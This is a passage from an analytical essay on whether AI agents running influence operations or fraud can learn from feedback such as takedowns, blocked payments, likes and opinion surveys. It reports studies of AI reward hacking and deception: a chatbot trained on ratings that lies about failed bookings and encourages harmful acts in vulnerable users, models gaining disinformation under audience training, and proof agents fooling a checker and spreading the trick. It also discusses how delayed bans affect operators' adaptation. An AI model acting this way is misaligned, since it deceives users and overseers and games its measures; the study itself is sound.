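Other people can also cause a takedown. The same Chinese user's reports described getting dissidents' accounts into trouble by filing complaints about invented violations, sometimes with fake evidence. If a rival did this to an agent's accounts, the agent might wrongly conclude that the platform had found a fault in its posts.

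### Survival and influence

A hypothetical example illustrates how an agent that learns from takedowns could go wrong. Suppose a platform removes a fixed share p of each kind of account every week. An account that gets r views a week then lasts 1/p weeks on average and gets about r/p views in total.

| Kind of account | Removed each week | Average life | Views per week | Views in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
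| Bland | 2% | 50 weeks | 20 | 1,000 |
| Opinionated | 10% | 10 weeks | 300 | 3,000 |
| Inflammatory | 50% | 2 weeks | 5,000 | 10,000 |

An agent that tried to minimise removals would switch to bland accounts. Its results would seem to improve every month, while its lifetime views per account fell to a tenth of what the inflammatory accounts got. Views don't measure persuasion either, so the table can't show which kind of account changes the most minds.

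Account survival matters to some operators. The influence-for-hire firm that Anthropic exposed in 2025 couldn't have built long relationships if platforms had kept banning its personas. But even for that firm, keeping accounts alive was only a prerequisite for influencing people.

Operations that attract little attention can still be taken down. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network, aimed mainly at France, that spent about $6,400 on ads and had about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram when Meta removed it. Meta also removed a network run from France and Spain that had about 184,200 Facebook followers. The report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it can't show whether smaller ones usually last longer.

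### What blurs the signal?

A platform can show an account's posts to fewer people without telling the owner. The owner sees only a fall in views, which could equally mean that readers have lost interest. An agent that misreads the cause might change a message that was working, or abandon an account that the platform had never noticed.

Platforms also often remove accounts without a useful explanation. WMAR's *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook* reports on two women whose Instagram accounts Meta disabled, apparently over child exploitation. When they asked what they had done, Meta said it couldn't tell them for privacy and security reasons. An operator who got the same answer would know the account was gone but not which post or behaviour caused the ban.

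Secrecy about enforcement hinders operators, but it also hurts real users. In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, upheld a ban on someone who had threatened a journalist. But the board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* calls the company's system for disabling accounts confusing and opaque. The board wants users to get clear information and a way to appeal, according to Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026). Game studios also hide how they detect cheating so that cheaters can't learn the thresholds, and players may then see bans as arbitrary, according to *AI moderation and anti-cheat systems* from the US law firm Fenwick. Companies could partly address this problem by telling users which rule they broke without revealing how the violation was detected.

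Mistaken removals probably obscure the signal less than one might expect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake, but that these mistakes affected fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content overall. So if an agent loses a fifth of its posts, random error is a poor explanation. But these figures cover content, not accounts, and mistakes are probably more common among posts that resemble banned ones.

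### Do delayed penalties slow adaptation?

The best evidence comes from an Instagram experiment in *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018), which studied services that sell likes and follows. Customers give these services their passwords, and the services use the customers' accounts to like and follow other people. Two of the five researchers worked for Facebook, which owned Instagram, so they could change how the platform responded.

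They divided the customers' accounts into ten equal groups. In one group, Instagram immediately blocked likes and follows above a daily limit. In another, it allowed the extra follows but removed them a day later. A control group faced neither measure. Over the six weeks, the services cut back to the limit as soon as Instagram blocked their follows, in a pattern that suggested software was making the adjustment. None responded to the delayed removals, although these undid just as many follows.

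The researchers then applied the measures to 90% of the accounts. The services again didn't react to a week of delayed removals, but did react when Instagram switched to blocking. In the following months, all of them moved their likes to where the block didn't apply. One service later moved its follows back to where Instagram was still removing them after a day, which suggests that it hadn't noticed the removals.

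This is strong evidence that a hidden penalty leads to less adaptation than a visible one, because the control group rules out most other explanations. But visible blocking eventually led the largest service, which DeKoven and colleagues estimated was earning over $800,000 a month, to stop taking payments because it couldn't get enough likes past the block. The services also had little reason to check whether follows lasted, whereas an influence operator would soon notice a missing account, so delaying a ban would only postpone the signal.

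Games companies have reached similar conclusions from experience. In *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, Koskinas explains that Riot Games delays and obscures its response to cheating in its shooting game Valorant because an instant block would let cheaters A/B test their software until a version got through. Koskinas works on Riot's anti-cheat team, and this is a practitioner's judgement with no comparison group.

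Some companies also delay bans and issue them together. Blizzard, which makes the game Overwatch, periodically bans tens of thousands of accounts at once using new detection criteria. A cheater caught in a wave can't easily tell which action from the past several weeks gave them away. But Blizzard acknowledges that players can usually tell its detection has changed only when a wave happens. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), which presents a cheat-detection system, notes that cheat makers usually update their software within a few days of a mass ban.

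Theory also suggests that grouping slows learning without stopping it. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (*Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, 2017) analysed a learner that sees only the total reward that arrives in each round, not which choices produced it. They proved that the delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the learner's losses. This could ruin a short campaign but would matter much less in a long one. Their result requires the learner to know the average delay or an upper limit on it, and assumes that the average reward from each choice stays the same over time. A platform can keep its delays secret and change its detection methods, so an agent would probably learn more slowly than the theory implies.

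Delays in banning cheaters also harm other players. In 2024, the median Valorant cheater finished six games before a ban, which Koskinas considers the fastest that current technology allows. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) estimates that cheaters in another game played for four days on average before the company banned them. The study also found that players picked up cheating from seeing it or being victims of it, so each extra day before a ban could create more cheaters.

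Some of this harm is reversible. Instagram could delete the fake follows, and Riot planned to restore the ranking points that players had lost to cheaters. But a platform can't take back a post that people have already read. If it waited an extra week to remove 100 of the inflammatory accounts in the earlier example, those accounts would get another 500,000 views. The case for delay is therefore much weaker for propaganda than for fake follows, and weaker still for an account that is about to take someone's savings.

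Fast bans also have a drawback. Koskinas reports that cheaters who expect a ban within a few games now cheat as blatantly as they can until it comes. An influence agent with many spare accounts might likewise become more inflammatory, whereas an agent with few accounts would become bland.

### How do banned operators respond?

After a ban, an operator may open a new account and carry on as before, or it may learn from the ban and change its behaviour. If one batch of accounts lasts five days on average and the next also lasts five, the operator has probably just replaced them. If the second batch lasts fifteen, the operator may have learned something, or the platform may have become less strict. To tell which, an outsider would need to compare the new accounts with others that still behaved the old way.

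Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that copied newspaper websites, seems mostly to have replaced what Meta took down. Meta first disrupted it in 2022. A year later, Meta's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) reported that the company had blocked thousands of the campaign's web domains and its attempts to run fake accounts and pages. Since late 2024 the campaign has run large numbers of crude ads on Meta's platforms without building an audience, and Meta typically blocks the ads before anyone sees them. The ads stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month, then returned in March with the same tactics, aimed at Hungary before its election. By late May they were targeting France and Germany again.

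The Social Design Agency, one of the companies behind Doppelganger, had told its funders that being exposed was a success, so it may not have seen the bans as failures. An operator that wanted German readers, by contrast, would have had good reason to change its methods long ago.

The organisations linked to Doppelganger have also started separate campaigns with different tactics. One, run by the Russian state-linked organisation ANO Dialog, used invented media brands and personas to promote a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. Its Facebook pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400. Meta argues that steady enforcement forces operators to keep changing and makes their campaigns worse. That is plausible, but new clients and upcoming elections could also explain the change.

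Bans by AI companies have similarly mixed effects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a man in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. His software kept requesting fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, so switching accounts doesn't show that he was learning to write better propaganda. The report's clearest example of adaptation is from espionage. A Russian group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its hacking tools and revised the tools that had been detected.

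Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some operators had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* gives the example of a surveillance system in Mali, which the government ended up running locally on other models. Klein was discussing surveillance, but influence operators can make the same move. Anthropic can then no longer see the operation, and its bans no longer give the operator any signal, though platforms can still remove the accounts that post the content.

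### How does a blocked payment compare?

A blocked payment also signals detection, but a fraudster can learn more from it than a propagandist can from a ban. If a bank stops a transfer that a victim tried to make, the victim must have believed the story.

| What happens | Evidence about persuasion | Evidence about detection |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's payment arrives | It worked | Nobody has stopped the payment yet |
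| A bank blocks a victim's payment | It worked | The bank found something suspicious |
| An influence account stays up | None | The platform hasn't removed it yet |
| A platform removes an influence account | None | The platform found a reason to remove it |

In May 2026, Meta worked with the US Department of Justice, Thai police and other companies against scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million linked to the scam networks. A scammer who lost only an account would learn that someone had detected it, while one whose victims' money was frozen would also know that those victims had paid.

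Fraudsters also sometimes respond to enforcement by simply replacing what was blocked. When Meta blocked web domains that impersonated Taiwanese convenience stores, the scammers registered slightly different ones just as quickly. Meta eventually blocked more than 10,000 domains. But the scammers could also see which domains had brought in money, so they had a measure of success that didn't depend on how long each domain lasted.

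Blocked payments can also mislead. A scammer often hears about one only from the victim, and "my bank stopped it" is an easy excuse for someone who has become suspicious or for a decoy that was never going to pay. Still, banks are less free than platforms to hide what they have detected. A platform can quietly limit a post's audience, but a bank that let a suspicious transfer through to avoid alerting the scammer would risk its customer's money.

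## Can AI systems improve by learning from these signals?

An AI system can learn to be more persuasive if someone measures how its messages change people's opinions. Researchers have done this using more than 56,000 conversations, but covert operators rarely have that kind of feedback. Systems that learn instead from the approval of real or simulated people get better at winning it, and some do so by flattering people or inventing facts.

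### Three ways to learn

An operator can retrain a model on a reward, such as a payment or a like. Retraining changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that it produces more messages similar to those that were rewarded. An agent can also keep notes during a campaign and read them before its next move, without changing its weights. It might note, for example, that stories about prices get more replies than stories about crime. A system can also write many versions of a message, score them before sending any, and send the highest-scoring one.

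| | Signal it needs | What happens if the signal is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a reward | Thousands of scored examples, with errors that don't favour the wrong messages | The model learns the errors along with everything else |
| Keeping notes | A few results, each clear enough to trust | One wrong note can misdirect every later message |
| Choosing from many versions | A score that ranks the versions correctly before anyone has seen them | The system sends a message that the scorer overrates |

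An AI system could record a scam victim's large payment in its notes, and records of thousands of payments could be used to train a model to write messages or score them. A note about a single like is of little use, and training on thousands of likes may teach a model to do the wrong thing. But an AI system can be persuasive without learning during an operation. The agent in the romance-baiting trial used general-purpose models and still outdid the human operators.

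### Learning from measured opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation, so the researchers could measure the change directly.

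Researchers used measurements of how much conversations with AI models changed people's opinions to try to make the models more persuasive. In one of two approaches, they retrained two open models from Meta's Llama family to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This increased the models' effect on opinions by only 0.26 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, meaning a model that scores replies. It predicted how far a person's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. The smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

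Imitation may have failed because one person's change of opinion is a very noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was. Suppose conversations differ in true persuasiveness by a standard deviation of 3 points, while everything else that affects a person's answers adds a standard deviation of 20. The top tenth of conversations would then appear about 35 points more persuasive than average, but the true difference would be only about 0.8 points. A model that imitates them mostly copies conversations with people who were easy to persuade. A reward model can do better because it learns from both weak and strong conversations, and much of the noise averages out.

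As with picking the most-liked post, the gain from choosing among several messages depends on r, the correlation between score and persuasiveness, and z, the number of standard deviations by which the top score exceeds the average. If s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness in percentage points, the expected gain in points is

r × z × s

If message scores are normally distributed, the best of 12 messages scores, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 1.9 for the best of 20 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. An agent that picks the top-scoring message therefore only doubles its gain by writing 1,000 versions instead of 12, while it triples its gain by improving its scorer's correlation from 0.2 to 0.6. AI has made it very easy to write extra versions, but a better scorer usually requires better measurements of what people think.

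The formula also implies that even a good scorer may not help much when s is small. Across the commercial models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average. They suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would make s smaller and leave the reward model less variation to select from.

The Llama models were more persuasive but less accurate when the reward model chose their replies. The share of their factual claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points, and they made about one more factual claim per conversation. Across the experiments, models that made more claims tended to persuade more. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

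The reward model learned from opinions measured straight after each conversation, so it wasn't trained to predict which effects would last. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, only 36% to 42% of the effect remained. The participants were also paid to take part, so the reward model couldn't learn how to keep the attention of someone who would rather be doing something else.

Even so, the study weakens the argument that influence agents can't learn because they get no feedback in the field. An operator could pay for measurements once, in an ordinary survey, and use the resulting scorer in later conversations without surveying anyone else. The scorer would be less reliable for short posts, other countries or people who hadn't agreed to talk about politics, and the operator would need another survey to find out how much less.

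### Training for approval

Most operators get feedback that is closer to approval than to measured opinions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about training on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

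In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, simulated users tempted by drugs or violence gave the chatbot high ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

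The researchers then made most of the simulated users reward good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else normal advice. The researchers had made this easier by describing those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Still, scammers look for the same kind of rare, trusting person, and a model trained on payments might learn to recognise such people from what they write.

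Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding safety examples to training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues decided what their simulated users would approve of, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward bad advice. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had caused GPT-4o to flatter people, and later said that a new training reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

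### Training on a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for customers, votes and likes. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

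Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, compared two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then retrained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In the variant that did better on average, they also trained the model to predict the reasons that the simulated people gave. Finally, each trained model competed against its untrained self on new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception. The results for the better variant were:

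| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
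| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's best-known figures pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing from a different training method, and a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation from a different model. The table instead pairs each gain with the deception from the same model and method.

The clearest increase in deception was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. For Llama, the number fell from about 80 to 57, although its posts also became more popular. Sales misrepresentation rose by only three or four pitches in 1,024 for each model, which could easily be chance.

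"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked only for numbers that weren't in the source, so it would miss a false accusation that contained no number. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. El and Zou also counted populist phrases such as "take back", which appeared in about 27% of Qwen's speeches before training and 30% afterwards.

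Each training run took one or two hours on a single chip, and the whole project took about 75 hours of chip time. Computing power is therefore a minor obstacle to this kind of learning compared with finding a signal worth training on. Companies can refuse to retrain their own models for some purposes. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on election messages but allowed the sales and social media training.

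### Can a simulated audience replace a real one?

El and Zou used GPT-4o mini to predict what described characters would choose, rather than measuring real purchases or votes. One of the characters was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The simulated audience also had to pick one of two messages, so the trained model could win a larger share of the choices without increasing their total number. Real people can choose not to buy or vote.

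A model trained on this audience learns what GPT-4o mini prefers, which may partly be a writing style similar to its own. Real people may also have knowledge that a simulated audience lacks. El and Zou point out that real people could notice and penalise a made-up claim, which might reduce the deception.

The results also changed when El and Zou described the audience differently. With simulated people defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models still won more often. But election disinformation didn't rise on average, while populist language rose by 19%. If describing the same simulated public differently can change how much the models learn to deceive, the experiment can't show how much they would deceive after learning from real people.

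El and Zou checked one result with humans. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained Llama model's description in 56.2% of 925 choices, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that some of the improvement carries over to real readers. The close match is partly luck, because the margin of error would be about 3 points either way even if the choices were independent. It is probably larger, since the same 38 people judged 49 pairs between them. Nobody spent any money, and El and Zou didn't run a similar check for elections or social media.

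In a much larger test, which El and Zou cite, GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. Language models can therefore predict fairly well which experiments have larger effects.

Choosing between two similar messages is harder. The effects of the presidential ads that Swayable tested in 2020 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A simulator could reliably tell a 10-point effect from a 1-point effect and still be useless for ranking those ads. GPT-4 also failed to pick the best Upworthy headline more than half the time. Newer models probably do better, but an operator would still have to test their predictions on real people.

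Goodhart's law applies here too, because each round of training also rewards messages whose persuasiveness the simulator overestimates. After weeks of training, the simulator may be much less accurate about the agent's messages than about ordinary ones.

### Surveys, conversations and searches

Surveys can correct a simulator's mistakes, but they are slow and expensive. An agent that talks to people one at a time can get feedback more cheaply by reading their replies. In their later paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

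The reward model's success suggests that the text of a conversation contains some information about whether the conversation is working. But an agent rewarded whenever someone writes "you've convinced me" might learn just to get people to write it. It could wear them down until they agreed in order to end the conversation, or ask them to agree with something so vague that nobody would object. Its results would improve without any change in what people believed. The booking chatbot similarly learned to get good ratings without making any bookings.

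Search data is another clue, at least for operators who want to change what people talk about. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian influence operations now rarely try to change people's beliefs. In it, Jackson interviews Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who helped trace false stories about Volodymyr Zelensky from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516.

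Hardly anyone would search for an invented scandal without having heard of it, so a rise in searches is fairly good evidence that the story attracted attention. Searching also takes more effort than liking a post. But people who search may believe the story, doubt it or want to debunk it, so searches give an operator much weaker evidence that it changed beliefs.

### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

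Anthropic tests whether its models could run an influence operation by themselves. In the test described in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, the model gets tools for a simulated social media platform and has to carry out a campaign from start to finish despite moderation and opposition. One of the two scenarios is an attempt to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less safety training, to measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses.

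Anthropic concluded that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was still well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation. The fully trained version refused. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, reports that the model's helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. These rankings show that the models are improving, but not how close they are to running an operation alone. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the most powerful model in the world, so the September results may understate what Anthropic's best model could do.

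The test scores how effectively a model plans and runs the campaign. No real people see the posts, so the score can't measure whether the campaign would change anyone's opinion. A model could presumably score well by keeping its accounts active, posting on the right subjects and working around obstacles, all of which are easier to check than persuasion. Such a model might run a real operation competently for months without learning which posts had persuaded people.

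To test whether a model can learn to persuade from realistic feedback, researchers would have to show it likes and replies but hide any changes in belief. They could then check whether its later posts changed beliefs more than its earlier ones. *IO Factory* instead showed its AI manager the belief changes.

### When agents game the measure

Agents that share notes can learn faster than a single agent, but they can also spread a method that only appears to work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical problems and submitted proofs to an automatic checker. One agent found that it could turn an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The theorem's text looked the same, so the checker accepted the proof.

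The agent saved the trick in its notes as a breakthrough for future runs. The system also added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent proofs. The agents had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

These agents were doing mathematics, but influence agents would have plenty of chances to cheat in similar ways. For example, an agent rewarded for getting replies might discover that it can get them from its teammates' accounts, and record this in the shared notes as a successful method for the others to copy. Even if the operator didn't count replies from the group's own accounts, the agents might find another way to cheat.

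Fraud agents could game their measures too, for example by recording payments that victims had only promised, but their operator would soon notice that the money hadn't arrived. The operator of an influence campaign has no comparable record of changed opinions to check the agents' reports against, so the cheating could continue as long as the reported results looked good.

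## Does unclear feedback make influence operations less dangerous than fraud?

Unclear feedback probably makes AI agents slower to improve at influence operations than at fraud, but that doesn't mean influence operations are less dangerous. A post can change a vote without its author finding out, and a sponsor can keep paying for posts that nobody has shown to work.

### The argument

The case for worrying more about fraud runs like this:

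1. Repeated attempts turn into reliable success when an agent can recognise which ones worked.
2. Fraud lets an agent recognise success, because money arrives.
3. Influence operations mostly don't, because changed beliefs stay hidden.
4. So AI agents will improve faster at fraud than at influence.

These steps support a prediction about learning. To reach a conclusion about danger, the argument needs one more premise:

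5. The activity at which agents improve faster is the more dangerous one.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in print. Wei comes closest on the first step, predicting that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, but he doesn't discuss fraud.

### Harm that nobody notices

The evidence that agents need to recognise success comes mostly from tasks with one final answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the share of problems that models solved at least once rose as they made more attempts, but three common methods of picking out the right answer stopped improving after about 100 attempts. Picking matters in such tasks because only one answer can be submitted, whereas an influence operation can publish all 10,000 posts it generates. If 50 of them change someone's mind, they have that effect even if the operator can't tell which 50 they were.

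Recognising success does increase the number of successes. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages. A blind agent divides them equally between the versions it has written. A learning agent does the same with the first 5,000, then sends the other 5,000 in whichever version has done best. On average they get these results:

| True success rates | Blind agent | Agent that learns halfway | Gain from learning |
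|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 2.2% | 210 | 212 | 1% |
| 1% and 2% | 150 | 175 | 17% |
| 0% and 2% | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Nine versions at 0.5%, one at 5% | 95 | 298 | 213% |

In the top row the versions are so similar that the learning agent picks the better one only about 69% of the time. In the other rows it almost always picks correctly. With two versions, N messages and success rates p₁ and p₂, where p₂ is higher, an agent that picks correctly gains

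N × (p₂ − p₁) / 4

extra successes. That can never be more than half of what the blind agent gets.

A blind agent can make up the difference by sending more messages. With success rates of 1% and 2%, it needs about 11,700 messages to match the learning agent's 175 successes, which is a small disadvantage if messages cost almost nothing. If only one of ten versions is any good, it needs over 31,000.

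Political messages probably resemble the upper rows of the table more than the bottom one, because ads are often 50% more persuasive than average but rarely ten times as persuasive. If one version succeeds 1% of the time and the other 1.5%, learning halfway adds only about 9%.

But the table covers only one round of learning. If an agent found a version 20% better than the last in every round, ten rounds would multiply its success rate by about six. An agent that couldn't tell which versions worked couldn't easily match that. Recognising success therefore matters fairly little within one campaign, but it becomes very important over a long series of them, as long as there are still better versions to find.

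### How quickly can fraudsters learn?

Payments give a fraud agent clear feedback, but that feedback can be slow. If a romance-baiting scam takes two months to produce a large payment, the agent gets six rounds of feedback a year. If each round improved its success rate by 20%, the rate would triple in that year. Scams that end within a single conversation would allow many more rounds.

That is a forecast, since none of the insiders in the romance-baiting study described agents that learn from payments. The best evidence of an AI system learning to persuade real people comes from surveys of political opinions, because researchers can't legally run scams.

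### Clear signals in influence work

Operators can't see people's beliefs, but they can see the platform's count of how many people it has shown a post to. Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) argues that this number matters more than most researchers assume. A post's total effect is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect per person. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

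Some invented numbers show what this could mean for an agent. Suppose that a post one standard deviation above average has 10 times the viewers, that the same step in persuasiveness multiplies the effect per viewer by 1.5, and that the two are unrelated. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between viewers and total effect is

log 10 / √((log 10)² + (log 1.5)²) ≈ 0.98

An agent that only sought views would then come very close to choosing the posts with the largest total effect. But the calculation assumes that every post persuades people in the intended direction. If some posts backfire, extra views make them worse for the operator, who can't identify them from the view count. Bots also inflate views, and a million views in a safe state won't change the result in a closely contested one.

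An operator can see some harmful results without a survey. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms of AI personas could harass politicians, journalists and academics until they withdraw from public life, and an operator can check whether a journalist has stopped posting. Operators can also see news coverage, donations and signatures.

An operator can also pay for better feedback. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key. For persuasion, that work can be an opinion survey. Hackenburg and colleagues used survey data to train a reward model that scored replies. But the scoring barely improved commercial models, so an operator that already uses one may gain little from paying for a survey.

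The claim that influence operations lack clear feedback therefore holds best for beliefs and votes.

### Does skill carry over from fraud?

An agent might learn to persuade people by using scam payments as feedback, then use that skill in politics. Scams and political influence can both involve playing a character, remembering details of a stranger's life and keeping a conversation going for weeks. But there seems to be no published evidence that training an AI agent on scams makes it better at political influence, and no sign that anyone has tested this.

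The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason for doubt. A scam payment is an action, and the AI's effects on actions were only weakly correlated with its effects on attitudes (0.05 across 15 versions and 0.18 across eight strategies). How much people felt they had learned from a conversation correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.87 in the first experiment) but not with whether they signed the petition (−0.15).

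The experiments also suggest that an influence agent is at a large disadvantage when it can't see what people believe. The eight strategies raised petition signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so the best was only about 20% better than the average. Their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Some of that spread is chance, but choosing the right strategy seems to matter more for changing attitudes, which the operator can't see, than for getting signatures.

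Human fundraisers provide another rough test. For their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Canvassers normally find out at once whether someone will donate. When the canvassers tried to change people's views on UK policy instead, they moved opinion by 6.9 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public and 7.2 for amateurs picked through a persuasion tournament.

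Despite their long experience with clear feedback, the canvassers were about as good at changing opinions as talented amateurs. They did better than the randomly chosen group, but this may have had other causes, since they earned £140 an hour rather than £12, had a week to prepare, and took part in a separate experiment. This is weak evidence, and it concerns people rather than AI, but it doesn't suggest that fundraising skill carries over fully to changing opinions.

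Influence operators may not need skills from fraud. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best model at changing opinions in those experiments, and it also raised more money than the canvassers. The researchers gave it different instructions for the two tasks. An operator can get a more persuasive agent by switching to a better general model, without learning anything from its own campaigns.

### Who pays for growth?

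Fraud's second advantage is that a successful scam pays for more scams, which doesn't depend on clever learning. Suppose a script returns $1.50 for every dollar spent, and the operators put all the money back into it. After six rounds, $1,000 has become about $11,400. A script that returns 80 cents turns the same $1,000 into about $260. The failing script runs out of money even if nobody works out what was wrong with it. Real scammers take profits out and run short of money mules, so growth this fast couldn't last.

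An influence operation usually depends on what its sponsor believes about its results, which is why the Social Design Agency worked to impress the Kremlin. A sponsor who can't see results may cancel a campaign that works or renew one that doesn't. Sponsors can also pay to spread the methods. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes an Israeli firm that trained government employees in Angola in a course that included launching a supervised influence operation. A client can buy such a course without any proof that the operation will change opinions.

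But a sponsor's belief can last for years. After the first leak of the Social Design Agency's files, the think tank CEPA wrote that Putin and his aides still saw disinformation as a key tool. Doppelganger, which began in 2022, was still running ads this May. In October, Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) identified three sets of accounts that posed as US voters before the midterm elections. It linked them to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation that researchers first described in 2019. A scam that lost money for that long would have closed, but an influence operation can keep running, and one lucky success might do serious harm.

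Fear of influence operations can also attract money to them. In the podcast by Jurecic and colleagues, the historian Thomas Rid suggests that this fear has drawn in more countries and contractors, making an exaggerated threat more real. He jokes that overstating disinformation's effects can earn people money in Washington, Brussels and Moscow, perhaps most of all in Washington.

Some political content earns enough money to cover its costs. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a Cambodia-linked network that makes money from anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim content. The network has more than 500 Facebook pages, 2.8 million followers and 39 websites that pose as US news outlets. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a commercial network in Sri Lanka that spreads anti-migrant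 messages aimed at the UK.

If the owners of these networks want only money, they may not be running influence operations in the strict sense, but readers see the same posts. As in fraud, the owners can use their income to decide what to post next and to pay for more of it. They don't need to measure whether readers have become more hostile to migrants. An AI agent in their position could get better at attracting hostile attention without anyone tracking its effect on beliefs.

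In *The Influence Evolution*, Muñoz and Pericàs Riera (2025) imagined an AI influencer that adjusts its tone in response to likes and comments and negotiates its own sponsorship deals. They called this speculative and wrote that no fully AI-run influencer existed at the time. Aitana López, an AI persona run by humans, was already reportedly earning up to €10,000 a month.

### A close election

Suppose 3 million people vote in an election and one candidate is about to lose by 20,000 votes. An influence operation could reverse the result by switching just over 10,000 voters, or about one in 300. The operator might never know it had done so, because detecting an effect that small would require surveying about 350,000 people who had seen its messages and another 350,000 who hadn't.

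Few elections are that close. If the candidate's margin were equally likely to fall anywhere between a 10-point loss and a 10-point win, switching one voter in 300 would change the winner only about 3% of the time. Nobody has shown that a covert operation can switch that many voters, and opposing campaigns may cancel its effect.

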